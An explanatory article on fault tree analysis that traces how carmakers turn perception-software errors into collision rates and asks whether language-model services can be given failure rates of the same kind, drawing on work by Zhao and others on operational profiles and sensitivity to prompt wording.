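# Fault trees for general-purpose AI: what carries over from automotive perception

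## Fault trees and the numbers they need

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system can fail and how likely the failure is. An analyst picks one unwanted outcome, puts it at the top of a diagram and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to a 1961 study of possible faults in a missile launch control system. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic methods of this kind after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of success that NASA largely gave up on such numbers until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

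Carmakers have since added a newer kind of part to fault trees, perception software that has learned from examples to detect vehicles and pedestrians but sometimes misses one. They estimate how often it errs and enter that figure in a tree that ends in a collision. It is much less clear that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI, meaning a model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list. The same doubt applies to an agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. Understanding the difficulty requires knowing what goes into a fault tree and what kind of number each part needs.

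### Events, gates and where a tree stops

The unwanted outcome at the top of the tree is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are causes that the tree does not break down further, and the analyst assigns each one a probability or a rate. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

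Stamatelatos and colleagues advise the analyst to "think small" when drawing the tree, tracing each event to its immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The final cause may be a burst main in the next street, but an analyst who jumps straight to it can miss other causes. The analyst usually stops at the level of detail where the best failure data are available. Basic events therefore reflect practical decisions as much as physical facts, and a component with no failure data is an awkward choice for one.

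The top event must be defined precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. In one of the handbook's examples, a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, and the top event is the failure to meet that criterion. Every event in the tree is binary, meaning it either occurs or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues also caution that a fault tree includes only the faults that contribute to its top event, and of those only the ones the analyst judges realistic, so it does not model everything that can go wrong with a system.

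An event tree works in the opposite direction, forward from an initiating event such as a vehicle ahead stopping suddenly. It branches on whether the sensors detect the event and whether the brakes respond, and each path ends in an outcome, from an uneventful stop to a fatal crash. The probability on each branch is conditional on what came before it. Large safety studies use both diagrams, with fault trees supplying the probabilities for the event tree's branches. Working forward also helps analysts find harms that involve no collision, which they would miss if they only worked backward from one.

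### A small tree, worked through

For a car that drives itself in slow motorway traffic, the top event might be "the car does not brake for a stationary vehicle ahead". Suppose this can happen in two ways: the camera and the radar both miss the vehicle, or the brakes do not respond. The invented probabilities for each encounter are 0.01 that the camera misses the vehicle, 0.001 that the radar misses it and 0.000001 that the brakes fail.

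The two sensors sit under an AND gate. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(both miss) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That result and the brake failure sit under an OR gate. Here the probabilities add, less a correction for the cases in which both events happen at once:

P(top event) = 0.00001 + 0.000001 − (0.00001 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000011

The car fails to brake in about eleven encounters in a million. The correction is one part in a hundred billion, and analysts usually drop it.

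For larger trees, analysts use minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of causes that suffice for the top event. This tree has two: the camera and the radar both miss, or the brakes fail. The first set is minimal because neither sensor failure alone causes the top event. In one standard procedure, which Jahanian describes, the analyst works down from the top event, starting a new row for each input at an OR gate and listing the inputs side by side in the same row at an AND gate. When only basic events remain, the analyst strikes out the redundant rows, leaving the minimal cut sets. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results. The sum is slightly too high because it counts overlapping cases more than once, but for rare events the excess is negligible, and overestimating the risk is the safer error.

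The worked tree also shows that improving the camera reduces the risk more than improving the brakes. Making the camera ten times better lowers the total from eleven in a million to two in a million. Making the brakes ten times more reliable lowers it by only about 8 per cent, even though a brake failure alone can cause the top event.

Suppose that nobody knows the camera's figure, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of the top event then lies somewhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, a thousandfold uncertainty from one missing input. The calculation also assumes that the camera and radar fail independently. If heavy spray blinds both together (a common-cause failure), multiplying their probabilities gives a figure that is far too low.

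### Rates, demands and FIT

The probabilities in the small tree were all per encounter. Much of engineers' data comes instead as failure rates, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour of driving. Electronic parts fail so rarely that their rates are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails on a single use, so it has no time unit.

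Jahanian's worked example contains both kinds of number. It concerns an industrial protection system with three sensors, a logic solver (the device that decides whether to act), a relay and two valves. Each sensor has a failure rate of 0.00000005 per hour, or 50 FIT, and technicians test it every four years, which is 35,040 hours. Between tests a dead sensor gives no sign of its condition. Since a sensor that dies will do so, on average, about halfway through the interval, the chance that it is dead when the system needs it is roughly half the rate multiplied by the interval:

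½ × 0.00000005 × 35,040 ≈ 0.00088

For the logic solver, Jahanian starts from a fixed probability of failure on demand, 0.00056, rather than a failure rate. The two figures can now be used in the same tree. The system has a probability of about 0.000045 of being out of action at a given moment, and about 95 per cent of that comes from the case in which both valves have failed. Such concentration is fairly typical, if a little extreme. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the total.

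An analyst needs to know how long a fault can stay hidden to convert a failure rate into a probability, and how often demands arrive to convert a probability of failure per demand into a rate. For example, if a model failed once in a million requests, a service handling a hundred million requests a day would have about a hundred failures a day. The analyst can't use "one in a million" in a fault tree without knowing whether it means per request, per hour, or per some other unit.

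### Failures that come from the conditions

The 50 FIT for a sensor describes random failure. Parts age unpredictably, so one of two identical parts in identical service may burn out this year while the other lasts another ten. Software does not wear out, but it can fail because of its design or training, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. A detector that misses a stationary car in an image with the sun low behind the car will miss it again if given the same image. How often such images occur on the road varies, and engineers disagree on whether that is enough to give a systematic failure a rate.

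Anyone giving such a rate would have to specify where and how people use the system. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road and operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off system limited to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. The paper points out that the perception software also helps to judge whether the car is inside its domain, so a false reading can cause the system to switch on outside that domain and signal that the driver may let go of the wheel.

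A domain defines what can occur, and an operational profile gives how often, as a probability distribution over the demands that the system meets in use. A change in the profile can greatly change the failure probability even when the software and the domain stay the same. Suppose a detector misses one stationary car in a hundred when the sun is low and one in a hundred thousand otherwise (invented figures again). If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, the overall miss probability is about 0.00011. If it accounts for 10 per cent, because the buyers commute east in the morning and west in the evening, the probability is about 0.00101, roughly nine times higher.

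Someone also has to decide which outputs were misses. Software testers call the procedure for deciding this an oracle, and it may be a fixed rule, a human rater or another model. For a detector, the oracle can compare the output with a frame in which a person has marked every vehicle, and people will accept the result except in borderline cases. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend analysing failure instead of success for a similar reason: people may argue over whether an aircraft is a success, but hardly anyone will dispute that a crash is a failure. It is seldom that clear whether a piece of text is harmful.

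### Three ISO documents

Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, each cover part of this subject for road vehicles. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from random hardware failures or systematic ones. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as specified. Werling and colleagues use potholes to show what this assumption can miss. Unless the specification requires the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, an engineer who follows ISO 26262 will find no malfunction in a car that hits potholes at full speed, and will not add a safeguard against it.

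A camera system can be free of every fault that ISO 26262 covers and still fail to recognise a pedestrian, because it isn't capable of recognising pedestrians in all conditions. Such a limit in a system that works as built is called a functional insufficiency. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets it every time, and enough testing will always find violations. ISO 26262 requires engineers to fix each error they identify, so it gives them little guidance on a component whose errors they can reduce but never eliminate. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these insufficiencies. ISO's reasons for the new standard include a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, and ISO notes that these reasons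 are particularly relevant to machine learning.

The boundary between the two standards is somewhat artificial. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues, writing about BMW's experience, prefer to treat them together. They argue that for a car that cannot rely on its driver to intervene, much of the development work is the same, and keeping two frameworks aligned takes extra effort.

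The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), tailors and extends the other two for components that use AI. It covers these components' insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and focuses mainly on machine learning. It leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues see this as a problem because an engineer who applies it to a perception component must already have a target error rate for that component, and they think neither of the older standards explains how to derive one for a highly automated car.

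ISO drew up all three for vehicles. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Other specialists handle these for cars, but a user who sets out to obtain something dangerous is one of the main worries for a language model. It is not obvious that the model has failed, in the engineer's sense, when it supplies what the user asked for. Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. They count this as a fault in the system, which includes the attendant, but not as a failure of the bridge.

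An engineer drawing a fault tree for a product built on a language model will still eventually reach a basic event labelled "the language model produces a harmful output". What number, if any, could the engineer assign to it?

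## How carmakers turn perception errors into a failure rate

Most perception errors do no harm. Failing to detect a car two lanes away, or one that is pulling ahead, will not cause a crash. To include perception software in a fault tree for collisions, an engineer needs to know how often the software makes errors that could cause one, and how often traffic conditions are such that one of those errors would.

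*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) combines the two numbers in one model. MTBF is the mean time between failures, here the average number of driving hours between collisions. The researchers, from Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, want a self-driving car to be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver. They put the human rate at one severe accident in about 100,000 hours, so the car's target is one in 1 million to 10 million hours.

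### From a missed object to a collision

The software in a self-driving car perceives the road, plans a manoeuvre and sends commands to the brakes and steering. Oboril and colleagues model only the errors in perception, leaving brake and steering failures to established methods such as duplicate hardware. They also exclude planning errors because they assume the car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that includes a minimum safe distance. A planner that obeys these rules should keep the car safe as long as the software perceives the road correctly.

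In a Type I error, the software overestimates the risk by reporting an obstacle that isn't there or by measuring a car ahead as nearer or slower than it is. This can make the car brake unnecessarily. In a Type II error, the software underestimates the risk by missing a vehicle or by measuring it as farther away or faster than it is, which can keep the car from braking when it should.

An error of either type is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. Other researchers weight perception errors by their effect on safety differently. A safety-relevant error is also severe if it can cause a collision in the top two of ISO 26262's four severity classes, which range from no injuries to fatal ones. For the motorway, the researchers place a collision in those two classes if the speed difference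 on impact is more than 30 km/h.

A computer can apply these definitions to recorded data. When one car follows another, the computer counts a safety-relevant Type II error whenever the distance the software perceived is above the minimum safe distance under RSS and the real distance is below it. Suppose the minimum is 60 metres and the car ahead is 40 metres away, but the software places it at 80. The planner then doesn't brake when it should. If the software misses the car entirely, the perceived distance counts as infinite.

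Whether the error then leads to a crash depends on the traffic. Oboril and colleagues call a traffic situation potentially dangerous if and only if a perception error in it will cause a collision. For a Type I error, that might be another driver following too closely to cope with sudden braking. For a Type II error, it might be a stationary vehicle ahead. The collision rate is then:

λ = (λ₁ × p₁) + (λ₂ × p₂)

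Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the hourly rates of Type I and Type II errors, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of being in a situation where each type of error is dangerous. The mean time between collisions is 1/λ. In a fault tree, each product would be an AND gate joining an error to a dangerous situation, and the sum would be an OR gate. The researchers also give a longer version that calculates the rate separately for each speed range and type of driving, then weights each result by how common those conditions are.

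### The German motorway study

Oboril and colleagues illustrated the model with cars following other cars on German motorways at 80 to 180 km/h. They took their human baseline from official statistics for 2019, which recorded 19,980 accidents involving severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours of driving.

The traffic data came from HighD, which contains about 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. The researchers considered only missed vehicles and left out false alarms, which in this traffic would have to cause hard braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. Even a full second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the driver behind is following by less than 20 metres at 130 km/h.

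They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was less than five seconds from hitting it. The shares differ considerably with speed:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

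The contributions add up to 19.9 per cent, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. (The paper prints 0.176 for this total at one point, but its own data and results give 0.199.) For a million hours between collisions, the permitted rate of severe misses is therefore:

0.000001 ÷ 0.199 ≈ 0.000005 per hour

That is one severe miss in 200,000 hours of driving. Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below 0.00001, which is the right order of magnitude, but a system with an error rate of exactly 0.00001 would go about 500,000 hours between collisions, half the target.

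The summary gives the limit without a unit, which matters more than the rounding. A reader used to the error rates of image classifiers might take it to mean one error in 100,000 images. At five images a second, that would allow 0.18 errors an hour, about 36,000 times the permitted rate. The limit also covers only severe misses, so the detector may make harmless errors far more often.

The researchers then ran the calculation in reverse, from a measured error rate to a collision rate. They tested PointPillars, an academic detector that uses lidar (laser distance measurements), on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. It made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a new error gives 12.1 errors an hour, which the paper misprints as 12.1 a second. Multiplied by 0.199, that is one severe collision about every 25 minutes.

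No carmaker would sell such a system, and Oboril and colleagues chose it only to demonstrate the method. They had no suitable motorway recordings for the detector, so they used Lyft's. Those recordings lacked detailed speeds for other vehicles, so the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is standing still and their own car is moving at the speed limit. Counting the three misses as three errors instead of 17 raises the interval between collisions from 25 minutes to about 2.3 hours. The researchers acknowledge this problem and plan to account for how long errors last. Either way, three misses are too few for a reliable rate.

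A more basic weakness is that the formula multiplies the error rate by the probability of danger, which is correct only if the two are independent. In a companion study from Intel and City, University of London, *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) note that hazardous surroundings may be especially hard for the perception system. If a detector made severe misses three times as often in dangerous traffic as on average, the true collision rate would be three times the calculated one.

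Popov and colleagues also used the companion model to test the decision to leave planning errors out. In the HighD recordings, they found that at 100 to 130 km/h a new hazard began about 18 seconds after the last one ended. They then simulated 9,100 hours of driving, in which a car would meet about 1.8 million hazards. If the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000 but responded perfectly to every hazard it recognised in time, the chance of an accident over the whole period was almost 2 per cent. When one in a million of those correctly recognised hazards also ended in an accident, the chance rose above 80 per cent. These results are not predictions, because the researchers had no data on how often hazards turn into accidents and varied assumed values instead. But they show that a tiny failure probability can account for most of the total risk when the system has to respond every few seconds.

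### BMW's traffic-jam system

Carmakers can get around the independence problem by measuring how the sensors perform in the dangerous situation itself. Werling and colleagues do this in their account of the safety framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, where the driver must take over when asked. They warn that they sacrificed some realism to make their examples clear, especially in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method and don't measure how safe BMW's car is.

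To be acceptably safe, the system should injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same conditions, by some margin. In the example, manual driving leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 0.00000015 an hour. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure rate by adding one to the number of observed failures and dividing by the hours driven, so that a clean record does not produce a rate of zero. By that rule, if BMW relied on road testing alone, its cars would have to drive about 6.7 million hours without a severe injury just to match the human figure. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than seven years, and longer in practice because the system works only in traffic jams. If the engineers changed the software in the meantime, the hours already driven would be evidence only about the older version.

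BMW's engineers therefore divide the problem into hazard scenarios, each of which pairs a traffic situation with something the car might do wrong. For a short-lived scenario they calculate:

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Carmakers first assume that the car always does the wrong thing. If the resulting risk is small enough, they accept it. In one example, a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare that the system needs no special defence against it. If the risk is too high and the sensors could not realistically reduce it enough, carmakers can change the product, for instance by dropping automatic lane changes. Otherwise, they write a safety requirement and limit how often the system may fail to meet it.

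A partly blocked lane calls for such a requirement. The vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped between two lanes, and BMW's car will hit the stopped vehicle unless it brakes. Fleet data in the example put this at once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. A collision is certain if the car does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this scenario one fatal accident in a billion hours, which fixes the permitted probability of failure:

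0.000000001 ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

The car is allowed to fail at most once in 2 million encounters with a blocked lane. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful encounters, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving. Neither driving that long nor staging that many encounters on a test track is realistic. Instead, the design processes radar, camera and lidar data separately, and the car brakes when at least two of the three detect a blocked lane. Each sensor can then be much less reliable than the whole system, provided that the sensors seldom fail together.

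Next, specialists find out how well each sensor performs in this scenario. They list the conditions that might affect performance, such as the stopped vehicle's angle and position in the lane, the car's own speed, and rain, and then vary them on a test track. Werling and colleagues use simulated data to show why the conditions should be varied together. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs did not detect the effect of the stopped vehicle's angle. Testing all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs, showed that the angle mattered and that its effect depended on speed.

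Once the engineers know the relevant conditions, they stage the blocked lane 1,000 times, sampling those conditions from the distribution recorded by the customer fleet. In the example, the three sensors miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. To estimate each sensor's failure probability, the engineers add one to the number of misses and divide by the number of trials plus two, which gives about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. (The paper prints values ten times too small.) The sensor with no misses still gets a failure probability of about one in a thousand, because 1,000 trials are too few to justify a much lower estimate.

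Sensors can also detect an obstacle late, which a fault tree handles poorly because each of its events either happens or doesn't. Late detection may still leave enough time to brake from 50 km/h to 20, so counting it as a complete failure would exaggerate the risk. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle. They use fault trees early in development, then move to a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the variables that affect its probability. The network can represent, for example, that rain both shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. Treating those two effects as unrelated could understate the risk.

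A simulation then combines the measurements. For each of 100,000 simulated encounters, it draws a speed, a position for the stopped vehicle, a detection distance for each sensor and so on. It then calculates when two sensors would have triggered a braking request, the car's speed at any impact, and the probability of a severe injury. The average is 0.000056 severe or fatal injuries per encounter. At 0.02 encounters an hour, that is about 0.0000011 injuries an hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined.

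The simulation also shows why the design in the example failed its test. The worst outcomes cluster at high speeds, where the sensors react late and the car needs longer to stop. Lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful, and making the sensors react faster would cause more false braking. But the engineers notice that vehicles stop between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested. They therefore limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it, and set that limit so that the risk falls within the overall budget. They would not have found this solution from an error rate alone.

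The framework's measured probabilities cover only functional insufficiencies in the sensors and controls. Werling and colleagues know of no widely accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so they deal with programming faults through the development and testing practices that ISO 26262 prescribes. They also know of no method that can guarantee the list of hazard scenarios is complete. Once the cars are on the road, a team watches for unexpected clusters of emergency stops and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues report that the BMW system is performing as expected but give no field data.

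### Measured rates and assigned rates

Readers can't tell from a failure rate in a fault tree whether someone measured it or made it up to fit a limit. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) draw a tree with 29 basic events that ends in a collision. They set the total failure rate at 100 FIT, or one collision in 10 million hours. ISO 26262 uses this limit for random hardware failures at one of its safety levels, but they apply it "notionally" to the whole vehicle, including its software. They then "randomly assign" failure rates to the basic events so that the total stays within the limit. Perception receives 46.06 FIT, and they name it the most significant contributor to collision risk.

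The result mostly reflects how the researchers drew the tree. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision on their own, and their rates are all between 4.4 and 6.6 FIT. Eight of the 18 concern perception, so perception accounts for 44 per cent of the events and a similar share of the total rate, 46 per cent. If they had divided perception into four such events instead of eight, the same procedure would have given it about 29 per cent.

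The tree gives a rate of 6.46 FIT, plus or minus 0.92, at a 95 per cent confidence level for failing to detect an existing object, but that margin comes from repeated runs of the calculation, not from road or test data. It gives weather a rate of 4.48 FIT, which would mean that weather causes one collision every 223 million hours. Dai's (2025) master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, includes the same tree and also presents perception's leading share as a finding. The tree cannot show that perception is the main source of risk in self-driving cars, though it may well be.

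Assigned rates have a proper use as targets, and Dai and Kantarci do offer theirs to designers for that purpose. The other studies contain targets too, alongside rates that someone observed:

| Figure | Source | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situation 19.9% of the time | Oboril and colleagues | Measured in drone recordings |
| 12.1 severe misses per hour, counted by frame | Oboril and colleagues | Measured in 1.4 hours of recordings |
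| 0.000005 severe misses per hour | Oboril and colleagues | Target for a million hours between collisions |
| 0.0000005 failures per blocked lane | Werling and colleagues | Target from an illustrative risk budget |
| 46 FIT for perception | Dai and Kantarci | Assigned at random within 100 FIT |

The measured miss rate is about 2.4 million times the target in the row below it. The measurement comes from a single academic detector under worst-case assumptions, so it is a poor guide to a commercial car with several kinds of sensor. Still, the gap shows that a component's target is weak evidence of how well it performs.

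### Four preconditions

Both the Intel and Mobileye model and BMW's framework can produce a meaningful failure rate, but only under certain conditions:

1. The system works in a bounded domain, and engineers know how often each kind of demand arises there. Even for motorways this takes a great deal of data. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each HighD recording they added, and concluded that the set does not adequately represent driving on German motorways.

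2. There is a definition of error that people can check against a reference. The distance to the car ahead has a true value, and an engineer can compare the software's estimate with it.

3. Engineers can defend the assumption of independence wherever they multiply probabilities, or they measure the dependence and include it. BMW's approach uses different types of sensor and trains their software on separate data, but a stationary vehicle may still be hard for both radar and lidar to pick out from the background.

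4. The system stays fixed after testing, and its surroundings do not seek out its weaknesses. A stopped lorry does not wait for the moment when the camera is least likely to see it. An attacker might, and could use the same weakness again on every car that shares it. Dai and Kantarci give cyberattacks a rate of 5.28 FIT, as though they arrived at random like the failure of a worn part.

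## First view: failure rates carry over if use and failure are specified

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that engineers can give a language-model service a failure rate, even though people can ask it almost anything and much of what it writes has no true value to compare it with. Zhao works in software reliability, a field that was estimating how often programs fail long before language models existed. He thinks its concepts still hold and only the modelling gets harder. Before asking for a rate, an assessor has to specify who will use the service, under what conditions, and which outcomes count as failures.

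### Why software can have a failure rate

Zhao thinks even a systematic failure can have a probability, because assessors don't know every input that triggers it or which inputs users will send next. BMW's more cautious framework excludes programming faults from its measured probabilities.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over every demand x that users could make. P(x) is the share of all demands that x accounts for, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The operational profile supplies P(x) and the oracle supplies F(x). Zhao's version counts only dangerous failures, but the same sum works for any defined kind of failure. If a language model's answers to the same prompt vary, F(x) becomes the probability that the model fails on x.

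Nobody can list every demand, so testers draw a random sample from the profile and use the proportion that fail to estimate the failure rate. This works if the draws are independent, the software doesn't change, each test starts from the same state and the oracle is accurate.

The formula shows why a fault count is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

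Zhao has a similar complaint about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Many deliberately include hard questions, which help expose weaknesses but don't appear in the proportions that any particular user would meet. Testers can correct for this by giving less weight to cases that are more common in the test than in use, but they can't correct for cases that the test leaves out.

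Like the detector that misses cars in low sun, a language model therefore has no single failure rate. Its rate depends on what its users ask for.

### From a coin toss to a language model

Zhao compares five things whose failure probability someone might want to estimate. The simplest is a coin. The second is safety software of the kind that shuts down an industrial plant, and the others are an image classifier, a self-driving car and a language-model service. He compares them on ten points, and the language model stands out most on these five:

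| | Coin | Safety software | Image classifier | Self-driving car | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | One toss | One demand on the safety function | One image | A trip, a scenario or a distance | One task, perhaps over several turns |
| Failure | Tails when heads is required | Safety function not performed | Wrong class | Crash, near miss or unsafe manoeuvre | False, unsafe or incomplete answer, often a matter of degree |
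| Oracle | Looking at the coin | Specification and plant logs | Reference label | Vehicle recordings and expert review | Rules, human raters or another model |
| Profile | Known in advance | Demands at one plant | Images met in use | Roads, weather and traffic within the domain | Users, purposes, languages, histories and documents |
| Variation within one demand | None | Input tolerances | Small changes in the pixels | Slightly different positions and speeds | Wording, format, language and order of context |

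What counts as one trial is fairly obvious for the classifier, but for a language model it depends on the claim. For a service that sorts incoming emails, a trial can be a single answer, but settling a billing dispute can take several turns. The assessor then has to decide where the dispute begins and ends, and whether passing the customer to a human counts as a failure.

Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. In the German motorway study, a computer could compare the distance the software perceived with the real one. A customer support email can be factually correct but have a tone that one customer accepts and another doesn't. Zhao accepts a yes-or-no judgment if the assessor states which outcomes count as failures. He also wants the final estimate to account for errors made by the people or models grading the answers.

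A self-driving car's profile is already complicated, since it needs a probability for each mix of road, weather and traffic. A language model's profile has to cover factors such as what people want, how much they know and what they said earlier in the conversation. Zhao accepts a public dataset as a stand-in only if someone has shown how it relates to actual use. Company records would be better, but they are incomplete, and privacy limits an assessor's use of them.

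Conversation history adds a further difficulty. Earlier answers become part of later prompts, so 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir, Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting benchmark questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in long, unbroken conversations. They fitted a statistical model in which performance can shift between better and worse periods within a conversation. For Claude's reading tasks and GPT-5.2's coding tasks, it predicted later results better than a model that treated every answer as independent. The researchers conclude that ignoring the dependence may make assessors overconfident. However, they asked the questions in benchmark order, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversations is unknown.

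### One request in many wordings

A language model may answer the same question differently when only the formatting changes, whereas a calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" however the user spaces it. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes of prompt format that preserved the meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points. This maximum doesn't show how often users would encounter the formats that lowered accuracy.

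More recently, in *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning. They gave the original and reworded questions to 13 models, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across all wordings for 23 per cent of questions. Up to 47 per cent of questions received conflicting grades across their wordings.

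A small change in accuracy can mean a large change in the failure rate. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 94.0 per cent of school mathematics problems in their original wording, and 89.7 per cent on average across all the wordings. Its failure rate rose from 6.0 to 10.3 per cent, an increase of about 70 per cent. An engineer who had tested only the original wording would have entered a failure rate in the fault tree that was much too low.

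Some of the instability may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be steadier. But *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8 to 23 per cent of the answers.

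Changes that cancel out do not affect the failure rate, so they are no objection to the formula. Changes matter when one group of users favours wordings that the model handles badly. Zhao proposes adding a second distribution that describes how often the intended users phrase a demand in each way. The assessor would have to show that all the variants express the same demand and that the frequencies match actual use. Zhao suggests learning the frequencies from users' edits and rephrasings, but he does not give such a distribution for any real service.

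### Building a rate from groups of tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, had already turned these ideas into a working method, HIP-LLM, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). The method sorts tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises and data-science problems, and groups these into domains, such as coding. Testers count the correct answers in each subdomain. HIP-LLM then averages the subdomain results, weighted by how often users need each subdomain, to get a figure for the domain. It combines the domain figures in the same way to get one for the whole model.

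The method uses results from each subdomain to help estimate the others in the same domain. If testers have tried only a few data-science problems, the estimate for data science relies on results from other coding tasks. The estimate for a subdomain with plenty of tests depends mostly on that subdomain's own results. The method treats domains as independent, on the reasoning that failures in coding are weak evidence about failures in law.

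The researchers' reading tests show how much the weights can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of the questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, a multiple-choice test at high-school level. Its failure rates were therefore 9.1 and 44.8 per cent. If 80 per cent of users' tasks resemble BoolQ and 20 per cent resemble RACE-H, the overall failure rate is:

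(0.8 × 0.091) + (0.2 × 0.448) ≈ 0.16

With the proportions reversed, it is:

(0.2 × 0.091) + (0.8 × 0.448) ≈ 0.38

So the same model fails on about 16 per cent of tasks for one set of users and about 38 per cent for the other. Both mixes are illustrative. The researchers gave RACE-H shares of 10, 51.7 and 90 per cent, but these are no more realistic, because the researchers had no usage records and based their default weights on benchmark sizes.

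HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, which makes the contrast starker. If tasks are independent, the first set of users has about a 17 per cent chance of ten successes in a row, and the second has less than 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent on the two tests, would fail on about 11 per cent of tasks with the first mix and 15 per cent with the second. An assessor can specify the profile less precisely for a model that performs this evenly.

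GPT-4o's reported score on RACE-H may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 82.0 per cent on the same test, but elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on RACE-H. The arithmetic is sound whatever the true score, but the result may not describe GPT-4o. A wrong answer on a reading test is also very different from the harmful output that a safety engineer would want to count.

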